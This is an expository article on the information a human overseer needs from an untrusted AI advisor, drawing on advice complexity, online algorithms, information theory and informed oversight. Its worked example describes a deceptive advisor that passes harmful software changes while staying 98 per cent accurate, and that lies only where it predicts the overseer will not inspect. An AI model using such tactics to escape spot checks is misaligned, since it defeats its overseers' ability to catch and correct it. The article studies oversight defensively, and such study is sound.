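# How much information a human overseer needs from an untrusted AI advisor

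## The oversight decision and what "untrusted" means

In a common form of human oversight, an AI advisor examines a patient's record, a job application or a piece of software and makes a recommendation, and a human overseer makes the decision and is responsible for it. The advisor is useful because it knows more about the matter than the overseer does, but this also means the overseer cannot check the advice simply by working out the answer again. Calling the advice "untrusted" means only that the overseer does not assume it is correct. It may be wrong by chance, through a systematic bias or by design.

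Computer scientists, economists and AI safety researchers have each proposed ways to measure how much information the overseer needs to decide well. Their answers differ widely, largely because the three fields start from different assumptions about how advice goes wrong.

### A decision with and without advice

Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, give a model that fits most of these situations. There is an unknown state of the world $\omega$ (the patient has the disease or does not), about which the overseer holds some prior belief. The overseer also has private information, such as a doctor's impression of the patient, while the advisor observes something different about $\omega$ and sends a message. The overseer then picks an action $a$ and bears a loss $\ell(a,\omega)$. (Dworczak and Smolin work with payoffs; a loss is a payoff with the sign reversed.)

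Without an advisor, the overseer would choose the action that minimizes her expected loss given her own information, and that loss would be $\min_a \mathbb{E}[\ell(a,\omega)]$. If she learned the state $\omega$ before acting, her expected loss would be $\mathbb{E}[\min_a \ell(a,\omega)]$. Advice can reduce her expected loss by at most the difference between these two values, and advice that raises her expected loss above its no-advisor value is worse than none.

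Suppose an AI agent working on a company's software proposes 1,000 changes, one after another, and the overseer must approve or block each one. Twenty of the changes are harmful. The overseer knows that rate from experience but cannot tell at a glance which changes are harmful. The overseer loses 1 unit for blocking a good change and 100 for approving a harmful one. A careful inspection always shows whether a change is harmful, but the overseer has time for only 50 inspections. The advisor, which may be the agent itself or a second system, labels every change "safe" or "harmful".

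Without the advisor's verdicts, approving everything loses 20 × 100 = 2,000 units and blocking everything loses 980, so the overseer should block everything. If she uses her 50 inspections on randomly chosen changes, she will find about 49 good ones to let through, which lowers her loss only to about 931. Correct verdicts would bring it to zero, so nearly all of the possible gain has to come through the advisor.

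Approvals of this sort are already a practical worry. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents move fast and act across many systems at once, so a small mistake can cascade through a workflow. Writers use the word "oversight" differently, though. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) reserves it for policy and for review after the event, and would class approval before the act as "control". Most of the technical literature calls both oversight.

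### Noise, bias and deception

Suppose first that the advisor errs at random, flipping each verdict with a probability of 5 per cent, independently of everything else. An overseer who follows it will on average approve one harmful change and block 49 good ones, for a loss of 149, which is far better than 980.

An advisor with a blind spot might pass every change to a configuration file but judge all other changes correctly. If twelve of the twenty harmful changes are to configuration files, it makes only twelve errors, yet following it loses the overseer 1,200 units, more than having no advisor would. A deceptive advisor could instead pass all twenty harmful changes and report truthfully on the other 980. Its verdicts would be 98 per cent accurate, but following them would lose the overseer 2,000 units.

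The overseer might use her 50 inspections to check a random sample of the advisor's verdicts and see whether she should believe the advisor. The table gives the chance that she finds no error.

| Advisor | Wrong verdicts | Loss if followed | Chance that 50 random checks find no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (block everything) | – | 980 | – |
| Random error | 50 on average | 149 | 8% |
| Blind spot | 12 | 1,200 | 54% |
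| Deception | 20 | 2,000 | 36% |

So the advisor that does the least harm is the one the overseer is most likely to catch. An error rate alone is little help in deciding whether to follow an advisor, because the loss depends on where the errors fall. The 36 per cent figure is optimistic for the overseer. If the advisor can predict which changes she will inspect, it can tell the truth about those and lie about the rest, and she will never find a lie.

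The overseer can reduce random error by asking three times and taking the majority answer. If the errors are independent, this lowers the expected loss from 149 to about 22. It doesn't help with a blind spot, because the advisor gives the same wrong answer each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measures this difference by using the standard statistical split of expected error into squared bias, variance and irreducible noise. Bias is the error of a system's average or most common answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that. The paper's main metric, "error-incoherence", is the share of total error that comes from variance. The advisor with random errors would score 1 and the advisor with the blind spot 0. The deceptive advisor would also score 0, since it gives the same false answers each time, so the metric does not distinguish an accident of training from deliberate deception.

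The two differ in how they respond to countermeasures. A blind spot stays in the same place, so once the overseer has found it, she can inspect configuration files by hand and follow the advisor's advice on everything else. This approach can fail with a deceptive advisor, which can move its errors to wherever she has stopped looking.

A similar problem arises when the overseer learns over time. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) considers a learner that updates its beliefs on outcomes supplied by an expert. If the expert is merely imperfect, the learner's beliefs can still converge on the truth, but more slowly. An adversarial expert can steer a naively trusting learner towards the wrong conclusion by mixing genuine outcomes with misleading ones. A convergence proof that assumes a merely imperfect expert therefore doesn't guarantee that the learner will reach the truth when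 the expert is adversarial.

A rule that limits the loss whatever the advisor sends also limits it under noise and under bias, but it can waste useful advice. The crudest such rule, ignoring the advisor and blocking everything, gives up 980 − 149 = 831 units if the advisor was only noisy. Dworczak and Smolin choose to guard against every possible message. They note that this choice reflects an overseer who cannot rule out any output from a misaligned system, and need not reflect a belief that the system is hostile. "Untrusted" seems best read the same way, as meaning that the overseer lacks grounds for excluding the bad cases.

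### Worst cases, online problems and ski rental

The 149 above is an average-case figure, the expected loss under a stated probability distribution of errors. A worst-case figure is the largest loss over every possibility that the analysis allows. For the same noisy advisor it is 2,980, the loss if all 1,000 verdicts are wrong. That figure is too pessimistic for planning when errors are independent and occur at a rate of 5 per cent. Worst-case analysis is useful when no one can justify a particular distribution, which is usually the case with an advisor that might be deceptive.

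Advice comes in bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and $k$ bits distinguish $2^k$ possibilities. Each verdict on a proposed change is one bit, so 1,000 bits are enough to convey the right decision on every change.

Much of the theory concerns online problems, in which each decision is final and the decider makes it before knowing the later inputs. ("Online" has nothing to do with the internet.) The approvals are an online problem if the overseer must rule on each change before she sees the next. Boyar, Favrholdt and colleagues (2016), in *Online Algorithms with Advice*, survey the field and give its standard yardstick, the competitive ratio: the worst-case cost of a decision rule divided by the cost of the best decisions in hindsight. Formally, a rule is strictly $c$-competitive if on every input $I$

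$$\mathrm{ALG}(I) \le c \cdot \mathrm{OPT}(I),$$

where $\mathrm{ALG}$ is the cost of the rule and $\mathrm{OPT}$ the cost of a planner who saw the whole input in advance. The ratio is the smallest such $c$. Boyar and colleagues suggest picturing the input as the work of a malicious adversary who knows the rule.

In the approval case, perfect hindsight leads to zero loss, so the ratio of a rule's loss to the loss under perfect hindsight is infinite for any rule that ever errs. Subtracting the losses gives a more useful comparison. The ratio suits problems in which even perfect hindsight leaves some loss.

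Ski rental is the textbook example. A skier can rent skis by the day or buy them, without knowing how long the season will last. In the oversight version, a firm runs an AI system that somebody has to watch. Manual review costs 1 unit a day, while a single full audit costs $B$ units and makes further review unnecessary. The firm does not know $D$, the number of days it will keep the system in service. A firm that knew $D$ would review daily if $D \le B$ and audit on the first day otherwise, at a total cost of $\min\{D, B\}$.

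Without advice, the best fixed rule is to review by hand for $B-1$ days and to commission the audit on day $B$ if the system is still running. If the service ends before day $B$, the firm has paid $D$, which is also the optimum. If it lasts to day $B$ or longer, the firm has paid $B-1$ for reviews and $B$ for the audit, against an optimum of $B$. The ratio is

$$\frac{2B-1}{B} = 2 - \frac{1}{B},$$

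or just under 2.

No other fixed rule does better. A rule of this kind amounts to a choice of the day $j$ on which to audit, and the adversary's reply is to end the service on that very day, when the firm has just paid for an audit it will barely use. The firm's cost is then $j - 1 + B$. If $j$ is at most $B$, the optimum is $j$ and the ratio is $1 + (B-1)/j$, which is smallest when $j = B$. If $j$ is larger than $B$, the optimum is $B$ and the firm has paid at least $2B$. For an audit that costs 10 units:

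| Day of the audit | Worst length of service | Cost | Optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 days | 14 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 10 days or more | 19 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 15 | 15 days or more | 24 | 10 | 2.4 |
| Never | no limit | $D$ | 10 | no limit |

The firm puts off the large payment until the small ones have nearly added up to it. By then, it has wasted at most about as much as it had to spend anyway.

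Advice changes the picture completely, for good or ill. Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues (2019), in *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice*, observe that one correct bit, "audit now" or "never audit", makes the firm's decision optimal. If the bit is false and the firm obeys it, there is no limit to the damage. A firm that hears "never audit" and keeps the system for 1,000 days pays 1,000 units where 10 would have done. The factor of 2 that it could have secured alone is gone. (Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that, for fixed rules, a single bit used with caution achieves as good a trade-off as advice of any length.)

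### From informed oversight to five measures

In AI safety, the question goes back to a problem that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in 2016 under the name "informed oversight". He had proposed training AI systems to take the actions that a human overseer would rate highly. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that this proposal assumes a more intelligent agent, given time to think, can adequately judge the work of a less intelligent one. Its counterexample is a system that writes novels. The system may be much less intelligent than its human judge and still plagiarise a book without the judge detecting it, because copying a book with a few changes is easier than finding the source.

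The LessWrong post *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) states the difficulty more formally. The system produces an output $y$ whose true value is $U(y)$, and the overseer rewards it with an estimate $B(y)$. Training on the reward is as good as training on the true value only if the system cannot foresee errors in the estimate. It often can, because it may have worked out things while producing $y$ that the overseer never considered. If the system solves a Sudoku and hands over only part of the grid, even a cleverer overseer who finds a different solution can't tell whether that part belongs to a full solution.

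The Sudoku overseer lacks only the rest of the grid, which would settle the matter and which she could check in a minute. Taylor and colleagues report Christiano's suggestion to train the system to output a report with each action, such as a list of the works that a story borrows from. They add that nobody knows what form of report would be open-ended enough to expose an offence the designers did not think of, or how to reward a system for a report that lowers the score of its own action. They distinguish informed oversight, where the problem is that the system is complex and may deceive, from "scalable oversight", where the problem is that human feedback is expensive. The overseer with 1,000 approvals and time for 50 inspections has both problems, and unlike the overseers in the 2016 examples, she is not cleverer than the system.

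Research on this problem measures the guidance an overseer needs in five ways, and the units do not convert into one another. Advice complexity is the number of bits of correct advice that a decision rule needs to reach a given competitive ratio. Boyar and colleagues explain that these bits come from an oracle that knows the entire input and never errs. Consistency is the competitive ratio when a prediction is right, and robustness is the competitive ratio that holds however wrong the prediction is. The alignment probability is the chance that the advisor truthfully reports what it knows, and Dworczak and Smolin use it to derive how much the overseer should let any report influence her. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity in *Debate is efficient with your time* as the fewest bits that a human judge must read to correctly decide a dispute between two AI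 systems, neither of which she trusts. Finally, *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), part of a line of work that began with Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem, counts the rounds of conversation that a human and a model need before their estimates agree to within a set tolerance.

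## Counting the bits of correct advice a decision needs

Advice complexity assumes an advisor that is never wrong, so it gives a lower bound on the information an overseer needs from an untrusted one. If $b$ bits of perfect advice cannot bring an overseer to a given competitive ratio, then $b$ bits from an advisor that errs or deceives cannot either.

The minimum holds whatever the bits describe. *The Advice Complexity of a Class of Hard Online Problems* (Boyar, Favrholdt and colleagues, 2014) places no restriction on the content of the advice, which may encode facts that nobody could possess or that no computer could work out in a reasonable time. A proof that a ratio needs $b$ bits therefore shows that no information that fits in fewer bits is enough to achieve it. If a ratio needs a number of bits proportional to $n$, the number of decisions, then telling the overseer how many cases are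 still to come is not enough, because that takes only about $\log n$ bits (base 2). The same is true of the number of harmful cases and the position of the worst one. The researchers who discussed informed oversight in 2016 did not know what form an advisor's report should take, but a lower bound of this kind applies to every form.

The upper bounds are a less reliable guide to practice. Boyar and colleagues concede in their survey that an algorithm can do well with few bits by relying on advice that no one expects to have.

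### The oracle and how it sends its bits

*Measuring the problem-relevant information in input* (Dobrev, Královič and Pardubská, 2009) proposed counting the extra information an algorithm needs to solve an online problem optimally. An oracle sees the whole input and communicates with the algorithm in one of two modes. In the helper mode, it sends zero or more bits before each request, without being asked. In the answerer mode, it sends bits only when the algorithm asks, and must then send at least one.

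Both modes have a loophole, because the length of a message also carries information. An oracle that may send at most one bit can choose among three messages, a 0, a 1 or silence. Two later models close this loophole. In the tape model, the oracle writes an endless string of bits before the first request arrives, and the algorithm reads as many as it wants. The advice complexity is the largest number of bits it reads on any input of a given length. Because the tape has no end mark, a number of unknown size must be encoded along with its length, and a simple code for 1,000 takes 21 bits instead of 10. *On the Online Weighted Non-Crossing Matching Problem* (2026) still treats the tape model as standard. In *Online computation with advice*, Emek, Fraigniaud and colleagues instead attach a fixed number of bits to every request. This is convenient when advice is plentiful, but the total is always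 at least $n$ bits, so the model cannot describe what a few bits would achieve.

In all of these models the oracle is honest, has unlimited computing power and knows the algorithm. The two have agreed beforehand what each bit will mean, so the algorithm never has to put its questions into words. A real advisor may have none of these properties, and the overseer can then lose the whole guarantee because of one false bit, as the firm that heard "never audit" did.

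### Paging: one bit per request

Paging is the problem of managing a small, fast memory. A reviewer whose desk has room for $k$ case files faces the same problem. Files are requested one at a time, and she must fetch any requested file that is not on the desk. Each fetch counts as 1. When the desk is full, she must first send a file back without knowing which files she will need next. An adversary who always requests the file she has just returned can force any deterministic rule to have a competitive ratio of at least $k$.

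One bit of advice per request is enough for the reviewer to make optimal decisions. The oracle chooses an optimal plan for the whole sequence of requests. With each request, it sends a bit that means "keep" if the reviewer would keep the file until its next request under that plan, and "drop" otherwise. When she needs space, she returns any file whose latest bit was "drop".

This works because the reviewer always has a "drop" file to return. If all $k$ files on her desk were marked "keep", the optimal plan would have those same $k$ files on its desk. It would also need room for the file just requested, which is not one of them, and $k+1$ files do not fit. The reviewer therefore never returns a "keep" file, and she fetches a file only when the optimal plan fetches it too.

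Suppose an overseer has room on her desk for two files and needs A, B, C, A, B and A, in that order. The advisor's bits, one per request, are keep, drop, drop, keep, drop and drop. She fetches A and B, returns B to make room for C, finds A still there, returns C to make room for B, and finds A again. She makes four fetches, the minimum possible. Always returning the file she used longest ago would have taken five.

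The obvious advice is to name the file to return, which takes about $\log k$ bits per request. Fewer bits are enough because the reviewer can return any of the "drop" files, so the oracle does not have to identify a particular one.

### The knapsack: one bit in all

In the online knapsack problem, items of various sizes arrive one by one, and the decider must permanently accept or refuse each as it arrives. The total size of the accepted items may not exceed a capacity of 1, and the aim is to fill as much of that capacity as possible. The items could be requests for shares of a fixed budget, for example. Here the ratio is the best achievable total divided by the total the rule achieves, so a ratio of 1 is again perfect.

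Without advice, no deterministic rule has a finite ratio. The adversary first offers a tiny item of size $\varepsilon$. If the rule refuses it, nothing else arrives and the rule has gained nothing. If the rule accepts it, an item of size 1 arrives that no longer fits, so the ratio is $1/\varepsilon$.

Böckenhauer, Komm and colleagues (2011), in *On the Advice Complexity of the Knapsack Problem*, show that one bit brings the ratio down to 2. The bit indicates whether any item larger than half the knapsack's capacity will arrive. If so, the decider refuses everything until that item arrives, then takes it, which leaves the knapsack more than half full. If not, she accepts whatever fits. Either everything fits, and she is optimal, or at some point an item of at most half the capacity does not fit, so the knapsack is already at least half full. In every case she has at least half of the best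 possible total.

A second bit does not help, and neither does a third. For a small number $\delta$, consider inputs that begin

$$\tfrac12+\delta,\quad \tfrac12+\delta^2,\quad \dots,\quad \tfrac12+\delta^{\,j},\quad \tfrac12-\delta^{\,j},$$

and continue with further items of size $\tfrac12+\delta$. There is one such input for each $j$ from 1 to $n-1$. The optimum fills the knapsack exactly by taking the last two items written above, and any other choice yields at most $\tfrac12+\delta$. If the advice has fewer possible values than there are inputs, two of the inputs, with turning points $i<j$, receive the same advice. They look identical up to item $i$, so the decider treats that item the same way in both. Taking it ruins the second input and refusing it ruins the first. Since $\delta$ can be as small as the adversary likes, the ratio comes arbitrarily close to 2.

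Böckenhauer and colleagues state the result for any advice shorter than $\lfloor\log(n-1)\rfloor$ bits. They also show that a number of bits of the order of $\log n$ brings the ratio as close to 1 as one wishes. The oracle lists the positions of the few large items in an optimal solution and says roughly how much room to leave for small ones. For 1,000 items, their formulas give:

| Advice | Competitive ratio |
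|---|---|
| None | no limit |
| 1 bit | 2 |
| 8 bits | still 2 |
| 239 bits | at most 1.1 |
| 999 bits | 1 |

With a million items the fourth row would need only 461 bits, and the last 999,999.

The figures depend heavily on how final the decisions are. If the decider may later discard items she has packed, one bit of advice achieves a ratio of $\sqrt2$, according to *Removable Online Knapsack and Advice* (2020), though a perfect result still takes one bit per item. If she may overfill the knapsack slightly, Böckenhauer and colleagues get close to the optimum with a number of bits that does not grow with $n$. *Online Unbounded Knapsack* (2024) studies the case where she may pack the same item repeatedly, for which the ratio is 2 without advice. An overseer who can reverse some of her approvals, or has some slack in what she may approve, could therefore need far less guidance than the strict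 version of her problem suggests.

### Uneven returns, and what coin flips can replace

In the knapsack problem, bits beyond the first do not improve the ratio until there are about $\log n$ of them. Paging follows a different pattern. For a desk that holds $k$ files, a deterministic rule without advice has a ratio of $k$, which is 100 for a desk of 100 files. With $b$ bits in total, the ratio is at least $k/2^b$, so three bits cannot bring it below 12.5. A large but fixed number of bits, however long the sequence of requests, brings the ratio close to the harmonic number $H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k$, which is about 5.2 for 100 files. To get below $H_k$, the reviewer needs a number of bits proportional to the number of requests.

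The number of bits needed to cross that threshold is still largely an open question, though the threshold's position is much better established. Boyar and colleagues report that about 322 bits per thousand requests are enough for a ratio of 2, while the best lower bound they know of is about 9 per thousand.

$H_k$ is also the best ratio a reviewer can achieve by flipping coins without advice, and Mikkelsen (2015), in *Randomization can be as helpful as a glimpse of the future*, explains why the two ratios are equal. An adversary can join many independent hard sequences of requests end to end. If one sequence needs $b$ bits to keep the cost to $t$, then $r$ of them need about $rb$ bits to keep the total to $rt$. An oracle whose advice grows more slowly than the input must leave most of the sequences with almost no advice, and on those the reviewer can do little better than by flipping coins.

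Conversely, an oracle's advice can replace coin flips. On any given input, some of the coin-flip sequences a randomized rule might use do at least as well as the average, and for most problems the oracle can pick one from a short list using about $\log n$ bits. For paging and several related problems with finitely many possible states, Mikkelsen therefore proves that algorithms whose advice grows more slowly than $n$ achieve the same ratios as randomized algorithms without advice, up to an arbitrarily small margin. *Randomized k-server in polynomial time* (2026) builds on this work to reduce the number of random bits that algorithms need for the $k$-server problem, in which $k$ servers must travel to requests as they arrive.

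Because of this equivalence, an overseer whose task is of this type can do as well by flipping a coin as by following a short message from a perfectly honest, all-knowing advisor, and nobody can corrupt the coin. However, the coin's guarantee holds only on average over the flips, and only against an adversary who cannot foresee them.

The equivalence does not hold for every problem. In the knapsack problem, one coin flip also achieves a ratio of 2, but more flips cannot improve on that ratio, whereas advice of order $\log n$ bits can. If a decider must choose between two options, either of which might be far more expensive than the other, one honest bit of advice identifies the cheaper one, while coin flips are nearly useless.

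In online bin covering, items arrive one at a time and the decider permanently places each in a bin. A bin is covered once its contents add up to at least 1, and the goal is to cover as many bins as possible. Without advice, the decider can guarantee half as many covered bins as a planner who knows all the items in advance. Boyar, Kamali and colleagues (2019) prove in *Online Bin Covering with Advice* that advice growing more slowly than $\log\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of items, does not improve this guarantee.

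The hard inputs begin with $n$ tiny grains, followed by about $n/j$ large items, each exactly $j$ grains short of filling a bin. The planner puts $j$ grains in each bin and completes each one with a single large item. The decider has to distribute the grains before she knows $j$, and she must use two large items to complete any bin with too few grains. Any one distribution of the grains can do clearly better than half only for a set of values of $j$ whose reciprocals $1/j$ sum to at most a constant. But the reciprocals of all the values up to $\sqrt n$ sum to roughly $\tfrac12\ln n$. So the decider needs roughly $\log n$ different distributions to choose from, and choosing one of them takes $\log\log n$ bits.

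With a number of bits of that order, she can cover 8/15 (53 per cent) as many bins as the planner. *Online Bin Covering with Exact Parameter Advice* (Brodnik, Nilsson and Vujovic, 2023) gives a method that reaches two thirds with about $\log n$ bits plus enough to write down one exact fraction. Going above 15/16 takes a number of bits proportional to $n$. In the closely related problem of packing items into as few bins as possible, 16 bits in total are enough to beat every rule that has no advice, however many items there are.

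The bin-covering threshold has little practical significance for inputs of realistic size, since $\log\log n$ is only about 4 when $n$ is a million. It matters because it shows that a little correct advice can be no better than none, and that two very similar tasks can differ in this respect.

### When one wrong approval ruins everything

In a variant of the earlier example, approving even one harmful change among the overseer's 1,000 proposed software changes is a catastrophe, and each change she blocks takes somebody 1 unit of work to redo by hand. She has to block every harmful change and wants to block few others. Her ratio $c$ is the number of changes she blocks divided by the number of harmful ones.

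This is the problem that Boyar, Favrholdt and colleagues call asymmetric string guessing. They use it to define a class of problems, Asymmetric Online Covering or AOC, in which the decider accepts or rejects each request and errors in one direction are merely wasteful while errors in the other are fatal. For the hardest problems in the class, the number of bits that is both necessary and sufficient for a ratio of $c$ is

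$$\log\!\left(1+\frac{(c-1)^{c-1}}{c^{\,c}}\right) n,$$

up to a term of order $\log n$. This always lies between about $0.53\,n/c$ and $n/c$. For 1,000 changes it comes to about 322 bits for a ratio of 2, 114 bits for a ratio of 5 and 55 bits for a ratio of 10. Without the last term, then, an overseer who is willing to block twice as many changes needs roughly half the advice, but for any fixed ratio the advice grows linearly with the number of decisions.

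The hardest problems in AOC include choosing points in a network so that every link has a chosen endpoint (vertex cover), choosing points so that no two share a link (independent set) and finding a short cycle. These problems differ enormously in difficulty when the whole input is known in advance. A computer can find the shortest cycle quickly, but it probably can't find even a rough approximation to the largest independent set quickly. When the problems are solved online, they all need the same amount of advice. The best online algorithm follows the advice bits and ignores the requests, because an adversary can present the requests so that the decider learns nothing useful from them.

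That last fact also limits the result, because a real overseer can usually tell something from the case in front of her and may know roughly how many bad cases to expect. The formula assumes the least favourable number of harmful changes, which for a ratio of 2 is between 184 and 250 in a thousand. If the overseer knows that exactly 20 are harmful, there are $\binom{1000}{20}$ possible sets of harmful changes, and the oracle can name the right one with 138 bits. Giving her a list of 40 changes that is sure to contain all 20 would still take at least 101 bits, because each such list covers only $\binom{40}{20}$ of the possible sets. This overseer therefore gets a perfect result from 138 bits, whereas the general formula requires 322 bits for a result within a factor of two of perfect.

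### Guessing a fraction of the answers

Suppose now that all errors are equally bad and the overseer only wants to get a certain share of her decisions right. This is the string-guessing problem. She faces $n$ yes-or-no questions, has no clue to any of them, and wants to answer at least a fraction $a$ correctly, whatever the right answers are. One bit is enough for half of them, since it can tell her whether "yes" or "no" is the more common answer. For any larger fraction she needs at least

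$$\bigl(1-H(a)\bigr)\,n \quad\text{bits, where}\quad H(a) = -a\log a-(1-a)\log(1-a).$$

$H$ is the binary entropy, the uncertainty in bits of an event with probability $a$. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain event. *Online Bin Packing with Advice* (2012) uses this yes-or-no form to prove lower bounds for packing. *On the Power of Advice and Randomization for Online Bipartite Matching* (2016) proves lower bounds for matching, using a version for questions with more than two possible answers.

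Suppose independent fair coin flips determine the right answers to the $n$ questions. Any fixed way of answering is then right on each question with probability one half, and by the Chernoff bound it gets $an$ or more right with probability at most $2^{-(1-H(a))n}$. Advice of $b$ bits lets the overseer choose among $2^b$ ways of answering, so the probability that at least one of them gets $an$ or more right is at most $2^{b-(1-H(a))n}$. If this bound is below 1, then for some sequence of right answers, none of them reaches $an$. To guarantee $an$ right answers, $b$ must therefore be at least $(1-H(a))n$.

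For 1,000 questions:

| Right answers wanted | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 29 |
| 75% | 189 |
| 90% | 531 |
| 99% | 919 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

An oracle that simply revealed answers would need many more bits. To guarantee 75 per cent, it could reveal 500 answers and use one more bit to give the more common answer among the rest, for a total of 501 bits. It needs fewer if it and the overseer agree in advance on a list of complete answer sheets, chosen so that every possible sequence of right answers differs from some sheet in at most 250 places. The oracle then gives only the number of that sheet. Such lists are called covering codes, and known results bring the advice to within about $\log n$ bits of the minimum. The oracle truthfully names the right sheet, but a quarter of the recommendations on it may be false, and the overseer cannot tell which.

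In related work in game theory, *Online Matching Pennies* (Gossner and Neyman, 2003) determines how much a "prophet" who knows the future play of a repeated game can convey to a "follower" during the game.

The same formula appears in information theory. Claude Shannon asked how many bits per symbol a sender needs if the receiver will tolerate a certain rate of error. His answer, the rate-distortion function $R(D)$, is the least mutual information between the true symbol $X$ and the receiver's version $\hat X$, taken over all schemes with an error rate of at most $D$. Mutual information, $I(X;\hat X)$, is the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning the other. For a fair coin, the uncertainty beforehand is 1 bit. Once the receiver has $\hat X$, her only remaining doubt is whether it is wrong, which amounts to at most $H(D)$. Hence

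$$R(D) = 1-H(D) \qquad \text{for } D\le\tfrac12,$$

and a scheme whose errors are independent of the receiver's version attains this value. Setting $D=1-a$ gives $1-H(a)$, the string-guessing bound per question.

Shannon's problem concerns the average over random sequences, and string guessing concerns the worst sequence. The two give the same answer here because a sequence of fair coin flips is as hard as any. With an unfair coin, the answers differ. If each change independently has a 2 per cent chance of being harmful, the overseer needs only about 141 bits on average to get all 1,000 right, since $H(0.02)$ is about 0.141. She needs no bits to get 98 per cent right on average, because she can call every change safe. At the original stakes, though, she loses more than twice as much that way as she would by blocking everything.

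### What a bit is worth

There is one well-known setting in which bits measure worth exactly. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, considered in 1956 a gambler who bets repeatedly and reinvests her winnings. She divides her money among the possible outcomes, and if outcome $x$ occurs she receives $o(x)$ for each unit she placed on it. To make her money grow as fast as possible in the long run, she should bet on each outcome in proportion to its probability. If she first receives a tip $Y$ about the outcome $X$, she should use the probabilities given the tip. Her gain in growth rate, measured in doublings per bet, is then

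$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(X\mid Y)\,o(X)}{p(X)\,o(X)}\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(X\mid Y)}{p(X)}\right]=I(X;Y).$$

The odds cancel, leaving only the mutual information. For a fair coin at even odds and a tip that is right 90 per cent of the time, the bettor places nine tenths of her money on the side the tip favours and one tenth on the other. Her money then doubles an average of 531 times in 1,000 bets. Without the tip, it would not grow. With a tip that is right 75 per cent of the time, it doubles an average of 189 times in 1,000 bets. These figures match those in the string-guessing table.

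The result assumes that the gambler values the logarithm of her wealth and can spread her stake over all outcomes in any proportion. An overseer who must approve or block a change cannot divide her choice this way, and her losses need not be logarithmic.

For general losses, Mikkelsen offers a weaker connection. Take a decision that recurs $n$ times with the same table of losses, the largest of which is $L$, and let $V$ be the average loss the overseer can guarantee without advice by choosing at random in the best proportions. To get the average down to $V-\varepsilon$ on every input, she needs at least

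$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\ln 2\cdot L^2}\,n$$

bits. This confirms that any fixed improvement in a recurring decision takes advice in proportion to the number of decisions. As an estimate it is loose. For yes-or-no guessing at 75 per cent it gives 45 bits per thousand questions, compared with the true figure of 189. For the approvals, with losses of 1 and 100, $V$ is about 0.99 per change, and the bound for halving it is a fiftieth of a bit per thousand changes, which tells the overseer nothing. When one kind of error is so much worse than the other, a count of bits puts hardly any limit on what the advice could be worth.

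Advice with the same number of bits can also differ completely in value. Suppose the overseer thinks a change is equally likely to be good or harmful, and can consult one of two advisors. The cautious advisor flags every harmful change and half of the good ones. The lenient advisor passes every good change and half of the harmful ones. By symmetry, their verdicts give the same amount of information about whether the change is harmful, roughly 0.31 bits.

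Without advice she blocks the change, for an expected loss of 0.5. If the cautious advisor passes it, she knows that it is good and approves it. This happens a quarter of the time and cuts her expected loss to 0.25. The lenient advisor's 0.31 bits don't reduce her expected loss, because she blocks the change whether that advisor passes or flags it. Even when it passes the change, there is a one in three chance that the change is harmful, and approving a harmful change would lose 100 units. If the stakes were swapped, so that blocking a good change (perhaps an urgent repair) lost 100 units and approving a harmful one lost 1, the lenient advisor would halve her expected loss and the cautious one would not reduce it.

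In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for everybody. Source $P$ is at least as good as source $Q$ for every decision-maker, whatever her losses and prior beliefs, if and only if someone who had only the output of $P$ could imitate $Q$ by adding random noise to that output. Noise never increases mutual information, so a source that is better in Blackwell's sense always carries at least as many bits about the state, but a source that carries more bits is not always better in his sense. Many pairs of sources, including the cautious and the lenient advisor, are not comparable in his ordering, and an overseer can choose between them only once she has decided how bad each kind of mistake would be.

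## Limiting the harm of a wrong prediction

No overseer has an advisor as reliable as the oracle of advice complexity, and a count of correct bits doesn't measure how much worse she will do if the advice is slightly or wildly wrong. In *Competitive caching with machine learned advice*, Lykouris and Vassilvitskii (2018) treat the advisor as a black box that may err in any way, and focus on how the competitive ratio grows with the size of its error.

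The approach suits the way learned systems fail. Developers train them to do well on average, so a system may gain accuracy on most inputs by making large errors on a few, and it can become inaccurate when the inputs stop resembling the training data. If a guarantee holds for every possible prediction, the overseer doesn't need to know the advisor's motives or error rate.

Lykouris and Vassilvitskii illustrate the idea with searching a sorted list. Suppose an AI agent has saved a million successive versions of a program, and a fault introduced in one version is present in every later one. The overseer can find the first faulty version in about 20 tests by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range. If the advisor names a version, she can test that one first, move away from it in steps of 2, 4, 8 and so on until she passes the point where the fault entered, and then repeatedly halve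 the range that is left. This takes about $2\log d$ tests when the advisor is off by $d$ versions, which is 8 tests for an error of 16 versions and about 40 for the largest possible error. The advice saves tests whenever it is off by less than about a thousand versions, and otherwise she does at most about twice the work.

### Prediction error and the three guarantees

Let $y_i$ be the true value of the $i$-th quantity the advisor predicts and $\hat y_i$ the prediction. The prediction error is a sum of losses, most simply

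$$\eta=\sum_i |\hat y_i-y_i|.$$

Write $c(\eta)$ for the worst competitive ratio of a decision rule over all inputs and all predictions with error $\eta$. The rule is $\beta$-consistent if $c(0)\le\beta$, and $\gamma$-robust if $c(\eta)\le\gamma$ for every $\eta$. It is smooth if $c(\eta)\le f(\eta)$ for some function $f$ that starts near the consistency and rises gradually. (Lykouris and Vassilvitskii used "robust" for what researchers now call smooth, and "competitive" for what they now call robust.)

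Smoothness and robustness are separate properties. In their survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) stress that a smooth bound may rise without limit as the prediction error grows, and then gives no protection against a very bad prediction. A rule can also be consistent and robust without being smooth, so its guarantee can drop from best to worst at the slightest error.

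### Caching with forecasts

Caching is another name for paging, the problem of the reviewer whose desk holds $k$ files. In Lykouris and Vassilvitskii's version, each time the reviewer requests a file, the advisor forecasts when she will next need it. If every forecast is right, she makes the fewest possible fetches by always returning the file whose next request is furthest away.

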